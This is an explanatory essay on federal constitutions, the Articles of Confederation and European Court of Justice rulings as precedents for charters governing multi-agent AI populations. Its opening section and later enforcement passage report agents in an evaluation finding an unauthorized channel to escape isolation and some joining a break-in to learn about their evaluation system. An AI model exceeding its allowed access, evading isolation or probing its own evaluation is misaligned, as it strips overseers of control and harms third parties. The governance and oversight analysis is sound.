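# Federal constitutions and international organization charters as precedents for AI agent charters

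## What is a charter for AI agents, and why look to federations and treaties?

A charter is a founding document that sets the powers, duties and procedures of a union of members. Examples include the Constitution of the United States, the Charter of the United Nations and the agreement that set up the World Trade Organization. The members, usually states, keep some power to decide for themselves, so every charter has to deal with the difficulty of getting members to follow common rules that they could often ignore without consequence.

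In 2026 several researchers proposed charters for populations of AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools, for instance by running code or placing orders. Its operator is the company or person that deploys it and is responsible for it, and its developer is whoever trained the underlying model. Many copies of one model can run at once, and each running copy is called an instance.

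Most safety research has focused on single agents. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that this is not enough once agents deal with one another, and starts with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI had intended about 1,200 agents to work in isolation during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The agents found an unauthorized channel, used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 of them then joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn about the evaluation system. One company ran all of those agents and could change their rules. When agents belong to many companies, nobody has that power, so the owners have to agree on rules.

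### Four features of an agent charter

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026), a research agenda from July, gives the fullest definition. It considers a building where agents act for occupants, owners, operators and regulators whose interests partly conflict. It defines a constitution as a list of higher-order rules that machines can interpret and enforce. The rules bind every agent admitted to the building, whoever developed it. They govern how lower rules, such as tariffs, permitted temperature ranges and access rights, are created, changed and ended. They are entrenched, meaning that they require a more demanding procedure to amend than ordinary rules do. Systems separate from the agents enforce them while the agents are acting.

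In Ghoroghi's design, that machinery is a digital twin, a continuously updated computer model of the building, placed between the agents' decisions and the equipment. A command that breaks the rules does not execute. Constitutional AI, the Anthropic training technique in which a model criticizes and revises its own outputs against written principles, shapes the dispositions of one model. A charter instead sets what a mixed population of agents may do, whatever their dispositions, and Ghoroghi regards the two as complements.

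The digital twin can be wrong, because sensors drift and any model of a building has errors. Ghoroghi claims only that an imperfect check is better than none, and the agenda leaves open who audits the twin and what an agent's owner can do when the twin wrongly blocks a command. Every harmful command in a building must pass through a valve or switch, and Ghoroghi counts buildings among the few settings where this kind of blocking is available. There is no such control point when an agent misleads a trading partner. Where commands cannot be blocked this way, a charter has to rely on penalties and on its members' willingness to comply, and the record of leagues, federations and treaties is most useful there.

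### Two proposals

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes an economy of agents with different owners that runs on a public blockchain through smart contracts, which are programs that anyone can read and that execute as written. The rules come in three tiers, and humans write the top two. The top tier fixes the mandate and the hard limits, and no agent can alter it. The middle tier sets the procedures for making and applying rules. Agents write rules only in the bottom tier, where they split a goal into tasks and set budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds. Five agents must sponsor a proposal, 60% must take part in the vote, and each agent has one vote. Before a winning proposal can take effect, software checks it against the top tier.

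When an agent misbehaves, its human owner is penalized and can lose a deposit. A panel of humans can freeze agents and amend the top tier. Ruan and Zhang hypothesize that the population as a whole will behave if each owner controls their own agents, which assumes that most owners are reasonable. Their April 2026 paper has no results to support this, because the main experiment, with 200 agents, was still in progress after pilots with five agents.

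*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an August report for the Australian government, classifies deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under "singular governance", one organization runs every agent. In "open environments", agents interact with unknown agents on the public internet, and no authority governs both. "Federated governance" falls between the two, with several organizations sending agents into a shared environment under a common framework and none of them controlling the whole. Federated governance has an agreement layer, in which contracts set the organizations' obligations, their liability and how they settle disputes. It also has an infrastructure layer, which carries the agents' messages and can check identities, enforce message formats and monitor the agent population.

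They compare some of these arrangements to nations under a trade agreement. They also use the example of a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which passes through two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization supplies a shared framework. Much of this has yet to happen in practice for AI agents. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connect agents to one another yet. In several of their commercial examples, the agent still negotiates with a human.

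### International organization, confederation, federation

Federations and international organizations range from loose to tight unions, and where most of them fall depends on whom the center commands, who enforces the rules, and who can change the founding document.

| | Whom does the center command? | Who enforces? | Who can change the charter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International organization (the United Nations) | Member states | Mostly the member states | The member states, by the procedure in the treaty |
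| Confederation (the American states before 1787) | Member governments | Mostly the member governments | The member governments, often only all together |
| Federation (the United States today) | Individuals directly, alongside member governments | The center's own courts and officials, as well as the members' | Center and members under a special procedure; neither alone |

In practice, a union can have features of both a confederation and a federation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) lists the usual features of a confederation: members may leave, they hold vetoes on many issues, and the center has no tax or electoral base of its own. It classes the European Union as a confederation but notes that it has several elements of a federation.

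Two of the three questions go back to *The Federalist 39*, James Madison's January 1788 defense of the proposed American constitution. Madison applied five tests to decide whether the constitution was national or federal, using "federal" to mean what is now called confederal. He found the operation of its powers "national" because the new government would ordinarily act on individual citizens. He found the amendment process mixed. A majority of the whole people could change a purely national constitution, while changing a purely federal one would require every state's consent. The draft required the consent of more than a majority of the states, but not all of them. Overall, he concluded that the constitution combined both kinds.

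The same holds for agent charters, and their labels can mislead. AgentCity's contracts act directly on agents, as a federation's laws act on citizens, but the agents have no say in amending the top tier. Reid and colleagues count any marketplace as federated if its terms come from a single platform. If the platform can also rewrite those terms alone, the sellers are more like the districts of a unitary state, whose powers the central legislature can take back at will, than the states of a federation.

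### Who are the members?

Comparing agents with states leaves open who the members are. They could be the operators or developers, with agents as the individuals under them, roughly like citizens in a federation (the operator reading), or they could be the agents themselves (the agent reading).

Suppose three companies send agents to a shared marketplace. Company A runs 40 agents, and companies B and C run five each. Under the charter, no member may send the catalogue more than 1,000 queries an hour.

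If the operators are the members, there are three members, and each has one vote on changing the rule. Company A's 40 agents share one allowance, which comes to 25 queries each, while B's five agents have 200 each. If one of A's agents pushes the total over the limit, A has broken the rule and is penalized. The marketplace still has to choose how to enforce the rule. It can order A to restrain its agents, as a confederation would, or block the offending agent's queries itself, as a federation would.

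If the same rule treats each agent as a member, there are 50 members. Each has its own allowance, so company A may send 40,000 queries an hour and company B 5,000. An agent that exceeds its limit bears the penalty, perhaps a suspension, whether or not that changes how it acts. Company A's agents cast 80% of the votes, and A can raise that share by starting more instances.

Which reading fits depends partly on the agents. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, use autonomy as the criterion. Trading algorithms on a financial exchange interact at great scale under strict rules, but they carry out strategies that their firms fixed in advance, so the society is one of firms. Agents that make most of their own decisions come closer to being members in their own right.

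Responsibility need not follow autonomy, though. Törnberg would hold identifiable human or organizational operators accountable, backed by records of what each agent did and which model it ran, because agents can change identity or disappear. A charter can therefore use one reading for voting and the other for penalties, as AgentCity does by giving each agent a vote and making its owner pay the penalties. The weakness of this combination is that an owner with many agents controls many votes. Ruan and Zhang's main defense is to require a deposit for every agent, which makes it expensive to add voters in large numbers.

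### The free-rider problem

Whoever its members are, a union exists to provide things they all share, such as defense, a common market or a system for catching fraud. Each member gains if everyone contributes, but gains more if the others contribute and it does not. This is the free-rider problem, which is easiest to see with numbers.

Thirteen American states joined under the Articles of Confederation, a charter that let their Congress ask for money but not collect it. Suppose the states were equal in size, and each dollar paid into the common fund produced three dollars of benefit, shared equally among them. A state that paid in a dollar would get back three thirteenths of a dollar, about 23 cents, and be 77 cents worse off.

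If all thirteen members pay a dollar, each receives three dollars and nets two. If one holds out, the other twelve dollars produce $36 of benefit, or about $2.77 per member. The holdout keeps the full $2.77, while each payer nets $1.77. Whatever the others do, a member gains 77 cents more by holding out than by paying, so if every member reasons this way, the fund stays empty and they all forgo the two dollars.

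The trap exists whenever a dollar produces more than a dollar in total but returns less than a dollar to the member that paid it. With the same threefold return, each member of a two-member union would get back $1.50 per dollar and would pay voluntarily. With three members, each would break even. With four or more, each has a reason not to pay, and that reason gets stronger as the union grows.

A penalty can deter members from withholding money if it exceeds 77 cents for each dollar withheld, or $1.54 if the union catches only half of the holdouts. Ruan and Zhang state the deterrence condition for AgentCity in the same form: the chance of detection, times the deposit, times the share the owner forfeits, must exceed the profit from cheating. But catching and punishing cheats also costs money, and each member would again prefer that somebody else did it. It therefore matters a great deal whether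 a charter gives enforcement to the center or leaves it to the members.

Agents can fall into a similar trap inside a single company. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a fixed daily pool of credits for a paid software service. Each agent uses credits whenever that helps its own task, so the credits run out well before the reset and every task stalls, including those of agents that used few.

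### When a lesson carries over

Some writers have already applied federal precedents to AI, mostly to consider how human institutions should share power over it. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat certain AI systems as a fourth actor in society beside the people, the state and enterprises. They take from Madison the idea of dividing power so that no actor dominates. For example, local communities could refuse an AI deployment, a central oversight body could compel evidence, and AI would be barred from some decisions, such as criminal sentencing. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) discusses "AI federalism", which means letting the American states experiment with their own AI rules, but favors consociation, a union in which distinct communities bind themselves by covenant and without coercion. Neither work sets out rules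 for a population of agents to live under.

Using the precedents for that second purpose takes more care, because a rule that worked among states may have worked for reasons that are missing among agents. Törnberg argues that principles from human institutions cannot be assumed to work for agents and need to be tested in experiments. A lesson from the history of charters transfers only if the conditions its mechanism depends on also hold among agents. Checking this means identifying the mechanism, finding out what it needed in the human case, and looking for those conditions under each reading.

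Reputation is a simple case. A state that breaks its word suffers for it later because other states remember, and because it will still be the same state next year. Operators mostly keep the same identity too, so the lesson that reputation disciplines members holds fairly well if the members are operators. If the members are agents, it holds only once somebody has built a system that ties each agent to a lasting identity. Otherwise, as Reid and colleagues point out, an agent with a bad record can come back under a new identity.

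The test also applies to failures. A league of states may have collapsed because its central body could not stop members from breaking the rules and could only complain afterwards. If the mechanisms Ghoroghi describes can block a forbidden action before it happens, a league of agents would not fail for that reason, and a form of union too weak for states might be strong enough for agents.

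## Why did the Articles of Confederation fail, and what did acting on individuals change?

The Articles of Confederation, the charter of the thirteen American states from 1781 to 1789, gave Congress large responsibilities but almost no means of its own to carry them out. Congress decided on war and peace, made treaties, borrowed money and directed the army. It relied on requisitions, which were demands that each state raise money or troops itself and supply them to Congress.

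### How requisitions worked

Under the *Articles of Confederation*, nine of the thirteen states in Congress had to agree on how much money to raise. Congress then divided the sum into state quotas, which were supposed to be proportional to the value of each state's land and buildings. Each state legislature passed its own taxes to meet its quota, collected them and sent the money to a common treasury. Congress also set the number of troops, and each state raised, clothed and armed its share. The Articles called troop requisitions "binding" and required every state to abide by Congress's decisions, but they set no penalty for a state that did not comply. Congress had no tax collectors of its own.

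In practice Congress lacked reliable land values. Grubb (2008), in *The Distribution of Congressional Spending During the American Revolution, 1775-1780*, compared the quotas with modern population estimates and found that Congress divided the burden roughly by population throughout the war. He also shows that Congress managed for so long without steady revenue by printing money, which the states promised to redeem later. This money covered about 77% of its spending from 1775 through 1779. When the currency collapsed, Congress had to rely much more on the states.

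The drafters of the Articles had reasons to rely on the states. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2009) points out that colonial government had always been local, Congress had hardly any administration, and the state legislatures knew local conditions and had the authority to tax. The drafters expected the states to carry out Congress's decisions without second-guessing them. By 1787 Madison was calling this a "mistaken confidence" in the legislatures' justice and good faith.

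In 1786 the Board of Treasury, which ran the union's finances, sent the states an account of what they had paid since September 1782.

| | Dollars | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Requested since September 1, 1782 | 11,977,062 | 100% |
| Paid in coin by June 30, 1786 | 2,712,004 | 22.6% |
| Paid in interest certificates by June 30, 1786 | 741,806 | 6.2% |
| Unpaid | 8,523,252 | 71.2% |

Congress's creditors received certificates for the interest it owed them, and states could use these certificates to pay part of their quotas. The states had paid 28.8% of what Congress asked for if certificates are counted, and 22.6% in coin alone.

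These percentages probably make the states look somewhat worse than they were. The total appears to include a requisition that Congress issued on August 2, 1786, after the period in which the Board counted payments. That requisition demanded about $2.17 million in coin. Leaving out just the coin raises the share paid to about 35%, so the states had still not paid most of the older demands.

The shortage was severe either way. In the two and a half years to June 1786, after covering the cost of the civil government, Congress had only $39,032 in coin left for its other obligations. The Board told the states that the union would dissolve unless they found a better way to supply the treasury. It partly blamed the states' tax laws, which mixed money for the union with money for the states' own use and depended too much on the diligence of local collectors.

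### Hamilton's argument

Alexander Hamilton, a delegate to the convention that drafted the Constitution, gave the classic explanation in *The Federalist 15* and *The Federalist 16*, two newspaper essays of December 1787. He argued that the union rested on a mistaken principle, that Congress should make laws for states as collective bodies rather than for the individuals who lived in them.

He argues that a law needs a penalty for disobedience, because without one it is only advice. A penalty can be imposed only through courts and their officers or through military force. Courts can enforce a ruling against a person, because an officer can seize that person's goods, but if a state ignores a ruling, only an army can enforce it. A union that commands only governments therefore has to choose, at every serious breach, between doing nothing and going to war.

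None of this would matter if the states complied willingly, but Hamilton gave several reasons why they would not. He argued that groups behave worse than individuals because their members share the blame, and that people who hold power resent outside control. Each state would also judge every measure by its own immediate interests, without knowing the national situation, so fully carrying out an important measure would require all thirteen states to agree to it separately.

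Partial compliance then tends to break down. Hamilton wrote that the states at first paid unequally, but those that had paid more began to ask why they should carry more than their share, and one after another withdrew their support. This is a free-rider problem in which each default also gives the remaining contributors a reason, and an excuse, to stop.

Hamilton did not think that force could fix this. Several states would usually be in default at once, and they would band together because they shared the same position. A large state could win over its neighbors or call in a foreign power, and the first such war would probably end the union. Hamilton called this the violent death of a confederacy. He thought it more likely that the union would end quietly, with the states that had complied copying the defaulters instead of fighting them.

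Even with an army, Congress would have had trouble knowing when to use it against a state that had not paid. The state could always claim that it couldn't pay, and Congress could seldom prove otherwise. The majority in Congress could then excuse its friends and punish its opponents.

Hamilton's remedy was for the union to act on citizens directly, through courts and magistrates, as each state already did. He considered the objection that a hostile state could obstruct federal law just as it had ignored requisitions. In response, he distinguished failing to act from actively resisting. When a measure needs a state legislature to put it into effect, the legislature can defeat it by doing nothing or by passing something deliberately weak, and the public may never notice. When federal law applies to citizens without the legislature's help, a state can stop it only by interfering openly, and it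 needs its own judges and people to go along.

### What the Constitution changed

The Constitution gave Congress the power to tax people directly and raise its own army. It created a Supreme Court, let Congress add lower courts, and set up an executive with its own officers. It also required state judges to apply federal law over conflicting state law.

A tax on goods landed in Boston shows the difference between acting on states and acting on individuals. Under the Articles, Congress would have to ask Massachusetts for money, and would get nothing unless the state voted a tax, collected it and forwarded the proceeds. Under the Constitution, a federal customs officer demands the duty from the importer and can hold the cargo until the importer pays. If the two disagree, a court decides. Massachusetts does not have to do anything, and it could prevent collection only by openly obstructing the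 officer.

Mittal and colleagues stress that the delegates of 1787 did not have to go this far. They could have kept the Articles and proposed limited repairs, which many contemporaries would have thought prudent. Reformers had already tried to give Congress a single import duty, but they failed because amendments needed the consent of every state. A union in which two governments acted on the same citizens was also untested at this scale.

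### Were the states really free-riding?

Hamilton was campaigning for ratification, so his account needs checking against the record. It doesn't easily explain why the states paid as much as they did. *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (Dougherty 2000) calculates what states would have contributed if each considered only its own gain and the benefits went to everyone alike. Typically only one state, or none, would have paid, but many did.

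Dougherty argues that states contributed because paying sometimes brought them benefits they did not have to share. He tests this in another chapter of the same book, *State Contributions and Private Interests*, using the Continental Army's distance from each state and the amount of public debt each state's citizens held. A nearby army protected the state in particular, and a state whose citizens had lent to the union stood to see some of its money return to them as interest. States with more to gain on either measure were more likely to fill their quotas.

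*An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) uses Dougherty's data on troops to test two explanations of why states contributed men to the army. Federalists such as Hamilton held that state politicians sent men when the army was protecting their own state's interests. Anti-Federalists held that the politicians understood their duty to the union and acted on it. The pattern of contributions mostly fits the Federalist account.

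Grubb's figures suggest a drawback to tying contributions to local benefit. Congress set quotas by population, but spending went where the fighting was, which from mid-1776 to mid-1780 was almost all in the middle states. The southern states received far less than Congress asked of them. Grubb suggests this may have weakened their attachment to the union, though he presents the work as exploratory.

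The economist Russell Sobel rejects much of this story. *In Defense of the Articles of Confederation and the Contribution Mechanism* (Sobel, 1999) argues that a collection rate should be judged against the alternatives available at the time. Congress collected a larger share of its requisitions than the states collected of their own taxes, and a larger share than the new federal government collected when it began to tax directly. On this view, requisitions were the better system.

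Dougherty (2001), in *Defending the Articles of Confederation*, replied that the Articles should be judged by whether the union got enough of what all the states needed. States could pay sizeable sums for their own reasons under a badly designed charter. Sobel answered in 2002 that the Articles were imperfect but better than direct federal taxation.

The two partly measure different things. A collection rate is the share of a demand that gets paid. A union that receives 40% of what it asks for has a better rate than a state that receives 30% of its taxes, but it may still be unable to feed its army. How much revenue is enough is also partly a political question. *The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation?*, an article first published in *Economic Affairs*, treats Congress's difficulty in raising money as an advantage of the system, and a reader who wants a small central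 government may agree.

Sobel's comparison weakens any argument that infers a bad charter directly from low receipts, since war and poverty made every kind of tax hard to collect. But poverty cannot explain the trend after the war. Dougherty notes in *The History of State Compliance* that the states then became more able to raise money and less willing to send it to Congress, as one would expect once they no longer needed the army to protect them from the British. This supports a narrower claim than Hamilton's: requisitions produced contributions where a state had its own reason to pay, but too little for purposes that benefited everyone.

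### Confederations that lasted

Some unions that governed through their member states lasted far longer than the Articles did. The Dutch Republic survived for about two centuries, and the old Swiss Confederation was already about four centuries old when Americans debated their Constitution. *The Federalist 20* treated the Dutch union as proof that a government over governments does not work. Anti-Federalists cited the Swiss as proof that the new Constitution was unnecessary, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Printz v. United States* (1997).

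The Swiss confederation's survival is more striking because its members disagreed about so much. After the Reformation, the Catholic and Protestant cantons could not agree on the wording of their common oath, and they last swore it in July 1526 (Gröbli, 2026, *The final oath of allegiance to the Old Swiss Confederacy*). The confederation continued without the oath until 1798. Andreas Würgler, in a 2008 volume edited by Holenstein, Maissen and Prak, counts it among the most durable confederations in history. Swiss Spectator's *The city-led Republic* attributes its survival more to a shared identity, pragmatism and flexibility than to its institutions.

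The Dutch Republic fought major wars, so it cannot have survived by asking little of its members. Most of its money came through the provinces, whose finances mattered much more to the state than central finances did, according to the Huygens Institute's *Provincial Finances of the Dutch Republic 1572-1795*. The province of Holland had most of the fiscal strength. A member that large may pay even when others hold back. In the earlier free-rider example, where contributions return threefold, a member gains by paying, whatever the others do, if it receives more than a third of the benefit, which no American state did.

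Hamilton had partly allowed for such cases. He saw nothing absurd in a league whose treaty fixed every obligation in advance, although he expected members to keep it only while it suited them. He objected to a common council with open-ended powers and no means of carrying out its decisions.

### Who administers the law

A federal law can bind individuals directly even when the states administer it. In modern Germany, the states administer most federal law, but federal statutes still bind people and companies, and anyone whom a state official treats unlawfully can go to court. The Articles left it to the state governments both to bind citizens and to administer the law. A requisition bound only the state, so when a legislature did nothing, no citizen owed Congress anything.

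In *The Federalist 36*, Hamilton predicted that the federal government would use state officers as much as possible to collect its taxes, and pay them for it. Unlike Congress under the requisition system, it could appoint its own collectors if a state refused.

American law later moved away from the German arrangement. In 1993 Congress passed the Brady Act, which set up a national system of background checks for gun buyers. Until the system was ready, the act ordered each locality's chief law enforcement officer to make a reasonable effort to check handgun buyers. Two sheriffs sued, and in *Printz* (1997) the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Congress may not compel state officers to carry out a federal program. Five years earlier, in a case about radioactive waste, it had held that Congress may not order states to pass laws either.

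No clause of the Constitution addresses the point directly, so the majority in 1997 relied on history, structure and the Court's earlier decisions. It read the events of 1787 as a deliberate choice to regulate individuals and leave the states as separate governments, accountable to their own citizens. Hamilton had feared that orders to states would achieve too little, but the Court worried that the federal government would gain enormous power if it could use the police of fifty states at no cost to itself.

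Justice Stevens, dissenting in *Printz*, argued that the Constitution had added a power over individuals to Congress's existing power to command states. Justice Breyer, also dissenting, pointed to Germany, Switzerland and the European Union, where the members carry out many central laws, partly because people there believe this protects local independence better than a central bureaucracy would. The majority replied that foreign experience was useful for writing a constitution but not for interpreting one, so Breyer's examples are still fair evidence for somebody drafting a new charter. Under *Printz*, Congress can still obtain the states' help by asking for it or by attaching conditions to federal money.

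### When operators are the members

If the members of an agent charter are the operators, a charter that only asks them to control their agents works much like a requisition. In the shared marketplace described earlier, the rule against sending more than 1,000 queries an hour would fail unless company A adjusted the settings of its 40 agents. A could claim that it had tried but that the agents were hard to control, and the marketplace would struggle to verify this. Companies B and C might then stop complying too. Dougherty's findings suggest that some operators would still comply because they would benefit from doing so.

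The comparison has a limit, because most operators are not sovereign. A court can fine a company and seize its assets without starting a war, so a contract with penalties can make orders to an operator enforceable. For Hamilton's argument, such a company is closer to a citizen than to a state. His reasoning applies more fully when the operators are governments, or when they are in countries whose courts will not enforce each other's judgments. Even where courts have power over operators, a lawsuit takes months, which is too slow to stop an agent that can do damage in seconds.

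The marketplace could instead enforce the charter directly on each agent. It could issue every agent a credential, a digital proof of who runs it and what it may do, and check each query against that credential. It could then refuse any query that breaks the limit and suspend the agent that sent it. Company A would not have to act, just as Massachusetts did not have to act for a federal customs officer to collect a duty.

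A marketplace can enforce rules on agents directly only if their credentials are hard to forge or lend and the actions that matter pass through a point where it can stop them. The body that runs the checks needs income that operators cannot withhold, such as a fee on each transaction. Otherwise it will run short of money, as Congress had by 1786 because states withheld their payments. Operators need somewhere to appeal when the system wrongly blocks an agent, just as importers could go to court. Operators could still do the day-to-day checking, as German states do for federal law, as long as the rule binds the agents directly and the central body can step in.

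Evasion is harder to deal with. Hamilton expected direct enforcement to force resistance into the open, where judges and citizens would see it. But an agent can bypass a credential check unnoticed by finding another route to the same resource, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they found an unauthorized channel for their messages. The marketplace would therefore have to monitor for traffic that bypasses the check.

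## How did courts turn a treaty into something like a constitution?

The American states gave their union authority over individuals by replacing its charter. In Western Europe, the European Court of Justice achieved part of the same result by interpreting an existing treaty. Six states had signed it in 1957 to found the European Economic Community, which later became part of the European Union. They had not settled whether private parties could rely on the treaty's rules in national courts (direct effect) or whether those rules prevailed over conflicting national law (supremacy).

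### A customs duty and an electricity bill

In September 1960 the Dutch company Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical used in glue from West Germany, and Dutch customs charged an 8% duty. Article 12 of the treaty prohibited members from raising duties on trade with each other. The company argued that the rate had been 3% when the treaty took effect in 1958, and that the Netherlands had raised it by moving the product to a new tariff category. The Dutch government replied that the old rate had been 10%, because officials had classed the product as glue. A Dutch tax tribunal paused the case and asked the European court whether a company could rely on Article 12 at all.

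The Dutch, Belgian and German governments argued that a private company could not invoke Article 12 in a national court. They said the article bound only states, and that another member or the Commission, the Community's executive, could already enforce it by taking the offending state to the European court. The European Court of Justice (1963) disagreed. It reasoned that a common market directly concerns the people who trade in it. The treaty also let national courts send the European court questions about Community law, which the court took as a sign that the members expected people to invoke that law in national courts. Article 12 was a clear and unconditional prohibition, so a judge could apply it without waiting for a parliament to act.

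The court also reasoned that, in practice, a case brought by the Commission or another government might come too late to protect the importer, and that companies defending their own rights would add a second form of supervision. It left the Dutch tribunal to decide whether the duty had actually gone up. The Commission supported the company on the principle but thought the duty had not increased.

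Van Gend en Loos left open what a judge should do when a parliament passes a law that conflicts with an earlier treaty. That question arose in Italy, which nationalized its electricity industry in December 1962 and created a state company, ENEL. *How European Law Became Supreme* (Arena, 2018) describes how a Milan lawyer, Gian Galeazzo Stendardi, planned the challenge. At his suggestion, his colleague Flaminio Costa, a customer and shareholder of one of the nationalized companies, refused to pay a bill of 1,925 lire, about €22 in 2018 money. The small sum helped because Italian law allowed no appeal on claims below 2,000 lire, and the treaty required courts of last resort to refer questions to the court in Luxembourg.

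The first small-claims judge consulted only Italy's Constitutional Court, which ruled in February 1964 that the nationalization law prevailed because Italy had ratified the treaty by an ordinary statute, which a later statute could override. By then Stendardi had brought a second case before another judge, who referred it to the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

In *Costa v ENEL*, decided in July 1964, the European Court of Justice contradicted the Italian court. It reasoned that the member states had permanently limited their own powers, each on the basis that the others did the same. If a state could override the treaty with a later law, the same rule would bind in one country and not in another, and the treaty's special procedures for members that wanted exceptions would be pointless.

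Italy kept its electricity company even though it lost the argument. The European court held that individuals could not rely on some of the articles Costa had invoked, and that the others prohibited only certain kinds of discrimination. The Milan judge found such discrimination in 1966 and ruled that Costa owed nothing, but later courts did not follow him. Arena argues that the mild result allowed the European court to establish the supremacy of European law without provoking much opposition from governments.

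### Which judges must act, and what if a state does nothing?

By the mid-1970s Italy's Constitutional Court accepted that Community law should prevail, but it reserved the power to set conflicting statutes aside. In 1973 the meat company Simmenthal had paid 581,480 lire for a health inspection of beef from France. It sued in a local court for a refund, and the European court advised in 1976 that such fees were in principle equivalent to customs duties. The local judge ordered repayment, and the tax authorities appealed. Because a 1970 statute had fixed the fee, Italian case law required the judge to send the matter to the Constitutional Court. He asked the European court whether he had to wait for the Constitutional Court to set the statute aside.

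The European Court of Justice's *Simmenthal* judgment (1978) required every national court to set aside, on its own initiative, national law that conflicted with Community law. Even a temporary obstacle to doing so was unlawful. This gave local judges in Italy a power that only the Constitutional Court had held there. Not every government found this alarming. Two weeks later, Britain's Attorney-General, who had read only a newspaper summary of the ruling, told Parliament that the principle seemed to match his existing understanding (Hansard, 1978).

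Direct effect works best for prohibitions. It is much less useful when a state has to create something, because a legislature can defeat the rule by doing nothing, as American legislatures had done with requisitions. Much European law takes the form of directives, which set a result and leave each member to achieve it through its own laws. A 1980 directive required members to guarantee workers' unpaid wages when an employer became insolvent. Italy missed the 1983 deadline. Andrea Francovich won a judgment of about 6 million lire against his employer, but the bailiff found the premises closed on every visit, so Francovich sued the Italian state.

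In *Francovich* (1991), the European Court of Justice held that a worker could not claim the payment guaranteed by a directive that Italy had failed to implement. The directive specified who should receive money and how much, but it let each state decide which institution would pay. The court still required Italy to compensate him for failing to act. A worker in his position had to show that the directive was meant to give individuals rights, that its text made the content of those rights clear, and that the state's failure had caused the loss. After this judgment, a state that ignored a directive could face claims from everyone it had harmed.

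### How a reference works

All four rulings came from the same procedure, which is now in Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A private party raises a point of European law in an ordinary national lawsuit. If the judge needs to know what that law means, the judge pauses the case and sends a question to the European court in Luxembourg. Any national court may ask, and a court of last resort generally must. The parties can request a reference, but the judge decides whether to make one. The European court then interprets the law, and the national judge applies that interpretation to the facts and decides the case in a national judgment.

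The procedure gets much of its force from its last step, in which a national judge applies the European court's ruling. In the 1960s the European court could declare that a state had broken the treaty, but it could not impose a fine, so a government that ignored the declaration mainly risked diplomatic trouble. Once a Dutch or Italian judge had applied a ruling, however, the government could ignore it only by disobeying its own courts, which it also relied on to collect taxes and enforce its other laws.

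National courts now routinely refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. It registered 580 new references in 2025, the most in five years, and 110 came from Italy. Its *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026) put the average length of its proceedings at 16.7 months. The procedure still depends on national judges, who can fail to refer a question or misapply the answer.

### Why did governments and judges accept it?

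*Revolutionizing European law* (Rasmussen 2014) uses government and Commission archives to show how uncertain the outcome was in these cases, though judges of the European court have traditionally presented the rulings as the logical consequence of the treaty. The Commission's legal service, led by Michel Gaudet, worked out the argument for direct effect and supremacy in 1962. Gaudet worried that national courts would reach different answers if they decided for themselves which treaty rules to apply.

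The judges accepted direct effect in Van Gend en Loos by four votes to three. The two who led the majority, Robert Lecourt and Alberto Trabucchi, had joined the court that spring, and one different appointment might have changed the outcome. Trabucchi's memorandum to his colleagues, the only surviving document from their deliberations, advised against ruling on supremacy yet because doing so would cause constitutional problems in Italy and Germany.

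It is also puzzling that the governments argued against direct effect, lost, and then did not change the treaty. Joseph Weiler gave an influential explanation in *The Transformation of Europe* (1991). From the mid-1960s, each government had an informal veto over new Community laws. Weiler argued that governments could accept being tightly bound by Community law because each could block any new law it seriously disliked.

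Rasmussen's archival research suggests a less orderly explanation. Until the mid-1970s national courts referred few cases to the European court, and most governments could easily ignore or contain the results. Changing the treaty would also have reopened difficult bargains over farm policy, the budget and British membership, and the governments never all wanted to attack the European court at once. The rulings took full effect only after 1986, when the members agreed to build a single market and no government could risk a reputation for ignoring European law. This weakens Weiler's account of the early years, since governments had little need for a veto over rules they could evade.

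Rasmussen's account does not explain why national judges gradually began to cooperate during the 1970s and 1980s. Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli argued in *Europe Before the Court* (1993) that the European court had given people below the level of government reasons to support it. Companies could escape taxes and regulations, lawyers gained new business, and lower judges gained the power to review national legislation. Politicians found it hard to intervene because the arguments were technical and legal. Simmenthal fits this explanation well, but Costa fits less neatly. Stendardi wanted to defeat a nationalization he opposed and had written about the primacy of Community law for years, so self-interest explains his case only if it includes political causes.

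Karen Alter argued that judges in the same country behaved differently because courts compete with each other. A lower court can use a reference to Luxembourg to get around a higher court whose case law it dislikes, while the higher court loses influence and has reason to resist. Italy's small-claims and local judges turned to Luxembourg when their Constitutional Court stood in the way. Alter also noted that politicians tend to care more about a case's immediate result than its doctrine, so a court can establish a far-reaching principle while letting the government win, much as in Costa.

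These explanations are compatible. Litigants and lower judges had reasons to use the procedure, and governments had too little at stake in the early cases to stop them. By the time the stakes rose, national courts were already applying the rulings.

### When courts did not apply a treaty

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution explicitly binds state judges to federal law, including treaties, so American judges did not have to infer supremacy. But the clause does not specify which treaties judges can apply without further legislation.

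The outcome of *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) depended on that question. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. The authorities had not told him that he could ask his consulate for help, although a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court, held that the United States must reconsider his case and those of about fifty other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court ruled that neither the international judgment nor the president's instruction bound the Texas courts, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. In the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The majority read this as a promise of future action by the political branches, so Congress would have to pass a law before judges could enforce it.

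The treaty wording in Medellín differed from Article 12's flat prohibition, and a different kind of court interpreted it. In Europe the treaty's own court decided whether its rules had direct effect, while in Medellín a member state's court decided, which is the arrangement Gaudet had wanted to avoid.

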